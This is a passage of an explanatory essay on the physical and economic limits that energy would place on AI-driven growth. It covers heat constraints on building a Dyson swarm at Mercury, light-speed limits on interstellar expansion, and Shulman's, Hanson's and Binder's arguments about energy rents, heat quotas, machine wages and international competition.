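The 31-year schedule would also produce too much heat. Near the end, machines would be lifting about 10 trillion tonnes a second and using 9 × 10²³ watts. If nine-tenths of that power became heat at Mercury, the planet's surface would have to reach about 21,000 K to radiate it away. That is more than three times the temperature of the Sun's surface and well above the temperature at which the machines would vaporise.

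Moving the refineries into space would reduce the heat released on Mercury, but the launchers would still give off some. Even if only 1% of the lifting energy became heat on the ground, the surface would reach about 3,800 K, hot enough to boil iron. To keep the surface at 1,000 K, already very hot for machinery, the work would have to be spread over about 220 years. If nine-tenths of all the energy became heat at Mercury, it would have to be spread over about 200,000 years.

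Thinner collectors would avoid much of this. Armstrong and Sandberg mention films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Excluding the struts, a swarm of such films would need only about 0.2% of Mercury, and even the 200,000-year case would shrink to about 400 years. The swarm therefore remains physically possible, but how fast it could be built depends on removing heat from the planet as well as supplying energy to it.

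A finished swarm would also eventually have to radiate all of the Sun's energy from its outer side, since heat radiated inwards would reach other collectors. A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would settle at about 630 K (360 °C), too hot for ordinary chips. Keeping computers at 27 °C would require radiators covering a sphere with a radius 1.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, beyond the orbit of Mars.

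The swarm would also heat the Earth, even if it left a gap for sunlight to reach the planet. The gap would reduce the swarm's power by less than a billionth. But the collectors would radiate waste heat in all directions, and the Earth would receive about as much energy from them in infrared as it now gets from the Sun, roughly doubling the total. To prevent this, the swarm's owners would have to direct the waste heat elsewhere, shade the Earth from it or leave much of the Sun uncovered.

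### Growth beyond one star

An economy that used all the Sun's light could grow further only by sending machines to other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that this would take surprisingly little energy. They estimate that a complete Dyson swarm could collect enough in six hours to launch probes towards every galaxy within reach. The probes would copy themselves using local material.

However much energy was available, this expansion could not remain exponential. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years the machines could occupy at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. Its volume grows as the cube of time:

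V = (4/3)πt³

This volume grows at a yearly rate of 3/t. After a century, that is 3% a year, and the volume takes another 26 years to double. After a thousand years, it is 0.3% a year, and doubling takes 260 years. Faster copying would not raise the growth rate, because the machines would already have used the nearby stars and could expand only as probes reached new ones.

An economy doubling every year, a continuous rate of 69%, would exceed the light-speed limit after 3/0.69, or about 4.3 years, roughly when its first probes could reach the nearest star. Even growth at the historical 2.1% a year would exceed the limit after about 140 years of expansion. About 17,000 stars lie within 100 light-years, enough for 14 doublings if they were all as bright as the Sun, but most are much dimmer. An economy doubling every year would need them all within 14 years, but its machines would take at least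 a century to reach the farthest.

Growth would slow further once the machines had spread across the thickness of the Milky Way's disc, around 1,000 light-years. After that, they could reach many new stars only by spreading outwards along the disc, and the area they could reach would grow as the square of time. If today's energy use kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would equal the light output of the whole Milky Way in about 2,600 years. Even light would cross only a small part of the galaxy in that time, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

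Using energy from other galaxies would raise the limit but not remove it, because the universe is expanding and the most distant galaxies are moving away too quickly for any probe to reach. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes launched at half the speed of light could reach about 116 million galaxies, and probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion. Four billion galaxies as bright as the Milky Way would allow only 32 more doublings of energy use. An economy that doubled every year would need all of that energy within 32 years, but reaching the galaxies would take billions of years because probes cannot travel faster than light.

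## Economic arguments: what scarce or abundant energy would change

Sunlight could give every person alive about a million watts of power, roughly 400 times what the average person uses now. Carl Shulman gave this estimate in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, a 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview. That much power would run 50,000 AI workers per person if each used only 20 watts, as a human brain does. Energy could still be scarce in such an economy, and the owners of sunny land or of permits to release heat could then collect much of the world's income.

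### A million watts each

Shulman supposes that people capture 5% to 10% of the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere. A million watts for each of eight billion people comes to 8 PW, a little under 5% of the 174 PW that the Earth intercepts. That is a third more than the 6 PW that Binder's panels would supply from all the planet's land. Floating panels on about 14% of the ocean could supply the remaining 2 PW, if engineers learned to build them on the open sea.

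The 20-watt figure is further from present technology. Today's AI servers need about 400 watts to match Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, so a million watts would run 2,500 AI workers.

| Energy supply | Watts per person | AI workers per person at 20 W | AI workers per person at 400 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman's estimate (8 PW) | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| Panels on all land (6 PW) | 750,000 | 37,500 | 1,900 |
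| The same, after storage and transmission losses (4 PW) | 500,000 | 25,000 | 1,250 |
| Panels on land, within 2 °C of warming after feedbacks (2.7 PW) | 340,000 | 17,000 | 840 |
| Today's energy use, if it were all electricity (20.8 TW) | 2,600 | 130 | 6.5 |

Chips would have to become 20 times more efficient to reach the 20-watt column, which would take 9 to 11 years at the recent pace of 30% to 40% a year. Uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match the brain matters more than this 20-fold gap. Across Carlsmith's whole range of estimates, a million watts would run anywhere from 25 to 250,000 AI workers on today's hardware.

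Shulman also mentions 10,000 human-sized robots per person, at 100 watts each. Like the AI workers, they would use the whole million watts, so a person could not have both.

Shulman values each person's 50,000 workers at more than $50 billion a year, assuming $100 an hour around the clock. Those numbers actually multiply to about $44 billion, which for eight billion people comes to about three million times the world's present output. Nobody could sell that much skilled work at today's wages, so the figure is a better guide to how far the price of such work would fall than to how rich people would be.

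### When energy counts as scarce

Energy is scarce when one more unit of it would raise growth or output more than one more unit of anything else. Kilowatt-hours, robots and hectares have no common unit, so a practical test is to ask which input would add most if its supply rose by 1%. In a competitive market, incomes give the answer, because buyers pay for each input what its last unit adds:

share of income = (output added by the last unit × units used) / total output

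The right-hand side is also the percentage by which output rises when supply of the input rises by 1%. By this test, labour is scarce today and energy is not. The economist Robin Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Spending on energy is usually less than a tenth. One per cent more labour would therefore raise output by about 0.67%, and one per cent more energy would raise it by less than 0.1%. Hanson concludes that a breakthrough in one small sector, such as energy or mining, could not speed up growth dramatically.

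The test works only for small changes. Losing half the world's energy overnight would do far more damage than energy's share of income suggests, because nothing could replace it quickly.

If machines did all the work, energy could become the scarcest input. If energy were free, Binder's all-solar economy would grow roughly three times as fast, but one that kept today's energy mix would grow less than a third faster.

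Energy can also become expensive long before all the available sunlight is in use, because a fast-growing economy has high interest rates. Money spent on a solar plant could instead have bought machines that copy themselves, so the plant has to earn as much as those machines would. Hanson and *The AI industrial explosion part 3* predict a sharp rise in interest rates.

Suppose a solar plant costs $1 per watt of rated power and its output averages 16% of that rating. Each dollar invested then yields 1.4 kilowatt-hours a year. With annual interest at 5% and wear at 4%, that electricity has to sell for 9 cents, or about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. In an economy that doubled every year, interest would be about 69%, and the same electricity would have to sell for 73 cents, or 52 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cheap robot labour could offset much of this increase by making the plant cheaper to build.

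### Rents, allowances and rival uses

Once panels covered all the usable land, further investment there could add little solar power, and the price of power would rise until some users stopped buying it. The extra income would go to landowners. David Ricardo described this kind of rent in 1817, using farmland. Suppose a solar farm in Germany, where sunlight averages 120 watts per square metre, earns just enough to cover the cost of its panels. The same panels in the Atacama Desert receive close to 300 watts per square metre and generate 2.5 times as much power. If both farms sell at the same price, the owner of the desert land keeps 60% of the revenue there as rent.

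Governments that wanted to limit warming would have to ration heat as well as land. Shulman suggests heat quotas, which countries could divide by population, past economic contribution or a mix of the two. If the world allowed 1.3 PW of heat from fuels, the cautious limit for 2 °C of warming, an equal share would be about 160,000 watts per person. At one cent per kilowatt-hour of heat, leasing out that share would earn each person about $14,000 a year.

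Such allowances would have to count the heat that a power source adds to the planet, regardless of how much electricity it sells. The owner of a nuclear station would therefore need about six times as many allowances as the owner of solar panels on average land that produce the same amount of electricity.

Data centres could probably outbid most other users of energy. At 400 watts per AI worker, a kilowatt-hour powers two and a half hours of skilled work. If an hour of that work sold for $1, a data centre could pay up to $2.50 per kilowatt-hour, minus the cost of its chips. That is about thirty times a typical price today. At $2.50 per kilowatt-hour, the energy to make a kilogram of aluminium, about 21 kilowatt-hours, would cost more than $50, and a home that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $25,000. Data centres would bid less as companies added computers, because more AI workers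 would lower the price of their work.

Farms would face the same competition for land. A good maize field yields about 10 tonnes per hectare a year, which averages 0.5 watts of food energy per square metre. A person who eats 100 watts' worth of food therefore needs about 200 square metres. Solar panels on the same land would average 8,000 watts at a sunny site, enough for 20 AI workers at today's efficiency or 400 at the brain's. A landowner who followed prices alone might well replace the maize, so governments would have to protect farmland or ensure people could afford to outbid the data centres.

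### Machine workers on a few watts

Hanson considers what machine workers would earn. He imagines computer copies of scanned human brains, but the argument applies to any workers that owners can copy cheaply. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody will make another. The copies compete for the same work, so pay falls until it just covers a machine's upkeep. For Hanson's machines, upkeep includes rent on a tiny body and a few cubic centimetres of space, occasional spare parts, a network connection, and a few watts of power and heat removal. Total wealth grows quickly, but the number of machines grows faster, so wealth per machine falls.

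At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 watts costs $14 a year and 400 watts costs $280. A person could not live on either amount. The economist Pascual Restrepo finds that where AI can do a job, human pay cannot stay above the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. Scarce energy would raise that limit on pay. The electricity for a 400-watt AI worker costs 3 cents an hour at today's prices, but it would cost $1 an hour at $2.50 per kilowatt-hour. Workers would gain less than this suggests, because their food and heating would also cost more.

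Hanson imagines many billions of machines, each a few millimetres tall, housed in the volume of one skyscraper. Just two billion of them at 3 watts each would give off 6 GW of heat, about six times the capacity of the largest AI data centre, so cooling could be one of their main expenses.

The subsistence result depends on unrestricted copying. Governments could license copies, or a few companies could limit their number to keep prices up. Hanson doubts that legal limits would hold without harsh worldwide enforcement, because cheap robots would be so profitable that a black market would supply them.

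### What cheap energy would make affordable

If something like Binder's ten-day solar grid worked, energy could be cheap until land ran out. The main benefit would be a wider choice of raw materials. Shulman argues that predicted mineral shortages did little harm in the past because miners switched to poorer ores.

If copper ore contained a tenth as much copper as today's average, producing a tonne of metal would take about 2,000 tonnes of rock. If energy use rose in proportion, a kilogram of copper would take about 370 MJ, or 100 kilowatt-hours. That energy would cost $8 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and $1 at 1 cent. Even with cheap energy, the mine would need about ten times as many trucks and crushers, and somewhere to put the waste. An economy could bear large increases in mining costs, because mining makes up only about 1% of output, according to Binder.

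Fresh water would become plentiful too. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours, and lifting the water 500 metres takes about 1.4 more. A square metre of solar panel generating 350 kilowatt-hours a year could therefore supply about 70 square metres of desert with a metre of water each year. Shulman suggests using desalination to make the Sahara habitable. The open ocean could also support much more life if pumps brought its nutrients back up, since most of them sink below the reach of sunlight.

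Cheap energy would help recycling plants recover metals from waste that contains very little of them, but it would also weaken one reason to recycle. Remelting scrap aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make new aluminium, and that saving matters less when energy costs little.

Production of chips and machine tools would remain hard to expand. The 80,000 Hours interview gives the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips. In 2022, TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. Even if it had paid no staff or suppliers and spent all its revenue on equipment, doubling its plant would have taken 17 months. Chip makers also hesitate to expand because an unused factory can bankrupt them. TSMC survived earlier slumps that ruined competitors, and Shulman thinks it still underestimates demand from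 AI.

Permission to build could be scarcer than energy or robot labor. In New York and San Francisco, building restrictions have pushed house prices to several times the cost of construction. Robots and cheap electricity would reduce that cost but not the value of a permit. Shulman expects people to spend more of their income on the goods and services whose supply grows least, likely including housing, medicine and safety.

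### Who gains

Human workers might do well at first. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction work. During this boom, more people might work in factories, and physical goods would become more expensive. Once machines could do nearly everything, most income would go to owners. Hanson expects the wealth of people who own real estate or machine businesses to grow about as fast as the economy.

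Shulman is not worried about poverty in a country whose government still answers to its citizens. Many governments already collect and spend a large share of national output, so if output grew a hundredfold, the same share would make people about a hundred times richer. Governments could also raise money more efficiently by auctioning natural resources. High taxes on wages or investment discourage people from working or investing, but charging for the use of sunlight does not reduce the amount of sunlight. The auctions could therefore pay for large incomes without shrinking the economy.

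Natural resources are very unevenly spread, however. Solar panels producing 40 watts per square metre and covering all of Singapore, which has 8,000 people per square kilometre, would supply 5,000 watts per person. Covering Australia, which has about three people per square kilometre, would supply 13 million watts per person. Shulman points out that most unused sunlight falls on oceans that no state owns, so an agreement to share the oceans or the heat limit could reduce this inequality.

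A bigger worry is that governments could become less accountable. Rulers have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. Binder argues that full automation could turn every state into a petrostate, whose rulers live off oil income and can ignore the population. Shulman shares this concern about dictatorships. Norway and Alaska spread their oil income widely, but elsewhere a small elite has taken most of it. A right to emigrate would protect people somewhat, if another country let them in.

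Even if energy were divided fairly, each person's share would shrink as the population grew. With population growth of 1% a year, a share of one million watts would fall to today's 2,500 watts in about 600 years.

### Competition and agreed limits

Shulman's comparison of nuclear power with nuclear weapons offers a historical parallel to Binder's argument that states would lose too much by holding back. Countries could reject nuclear power because it would have made their electricity only slightly cheaper, and no country became defenceless without it. But the great powers all built nuclear weapons, because nothing else offered the same military strength. A fully automated economy would offer both military strength and enormous wealth. Shulman expects that if the United States restricted it, somewhere like the United Arab Emirates would offer to host it.

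This argument is stronger the faster the economy grows. Shulman considers an economy that doubles every month, which would give a country with a one-year lead 4,096 times the industry of its rival. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, the same lead would give it twice the industry. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, also considers whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race.

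Small countries would soon run out of room for solar panels. The United Arab Emirates covers about 84,000 square kilometres, and panels over that whole area would supply 3.3 TW, about a sixth of the energy the world uses now. To grow further, the country would have to import energy, burn fuel, or build at sea or in orbit. Other countries can therefore influence a small haven's later growth, even if they cannot prevent that growth from starting.

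Competition also does the most harm at these shared limits. A country that released a petawatt of heat would keep all the output, while the whole planet warmed by up to 1.6 °C. Each country would gain by using more energy, even if all of them would be better off using less. The same problem applies to crowded orbits. Because breaking a limit would be profitable, there is reason to make it binding on everyone. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in them with countries that did not join. A heat agreement could use similar trade restrictions, though the profits from breaking it would be far larger.

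If countries agreed to leave half the land free of solar panels, an economy that doubled every year would reach its limit only one year earlier, but it would then stay at half the size it could otherwise have reached. A very rich society might accept this, and Shulman notes that people could protect the oceans by moving industries such as computing into space.

Speed limits are harder to agree on than size limits, because anyone who slows down first falls behind. Shulman still thinks it would be reasonable to double output every year instead of every month, and has some hope that countries would avoid the maximum speed. Elections every four or five years would be far too rare in such an economy. Shulman compares them to electing a British prime minister in 1800 who is still in office today. Countries would need to negotiate and set up inspections years in advance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence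 Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists monthly speed limits and compulsory pauses among the possible rules for research that AI does on itself.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Many economists doubt that such rules will be needed soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that standard theory allows AI to double the economy every year, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Explosive growth would require, among other things, rapid automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the goods that machines make, and firms willing to invest in making them. Scarce physical inputs could also prevent it. If energy use grew by 4.5% a year, it would take about 125 years to reach the 6 PW available from all land.

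The most developed argument for slow growth concerns tasks that machines cannot do. Suppose that machines do 95% of tasks and people do the rest, and that more of one can only partly make up for a lack of the other. If M and H are the amounts of machine and human work relative to today, a simple formula for output is:

output = 1 / (0.95/M + 0.05/H)

If machine work increases a thousandfold while human work stays the same, output rises less than twentyfold, and doubling machine work again adds less than 1%. Energy would then be abundant, even if the total supply were small, because human time would be the scarce input. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, finds that growth can stay steady for this reason even when automation is nearly complete. Jones and Tonetti make a similar case with historical data, but they call their numbers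 very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation has progressed.

Binder expects people to move from the automated tasks to the others. If that raised H twentyfold, the formula would give about 290 times today's output. Binder also distinguishes physical production from the value of everything people buy. Babysitting and live singing may stay human and take a growing share of spending, which would hold down measured economic growth. Factories could still double their output every year, and energy use depends on the factories. Shulman doubts that even babysitting would stay human, since a robot nanny could be patient, skilled and available all night.

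Institutions could limit the pace of change even if machines could do every task. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. For instance, AI may discover drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues see such delays as problems to work on, and ask how regulators could speed up testing. The five-to-ten-year wait for a grid connection is a similar delay. Binder counters that a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair point about whether an explosion would happen, but it does not help predict when energy would run short.

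Ideas may also become harder to find. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that research productivity is falling sharply, which weakens forecasts that rely on research speeding itself up. This objection is weaker against Binder's estimate, because copying existing factories requires no new ideas, but it does count against forecasts that doubling times will keep shrinking. Ord shows that growth can head towards infinity in a finite time only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Ord is writing about AI research, but the condition would be even harder to meet in industry, where smelters and power lines take time to build. Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, urges forecasters to think harder about what building a Dyson sphere would take.

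Decades of faster computers have not already sped up growth. Shulman's explanation is that computers could do only a small part of the economy's work, so adding more of them soon contributed little. In the past, doubling computing capacity raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. Shulman expects that fraction to rise towards one or more as AI becomes able to replace people across the economy. If it stays near a fifth while computing capacity grows more than threefold a year, sceptics will have good evidence that something other than energy is holding back growth.
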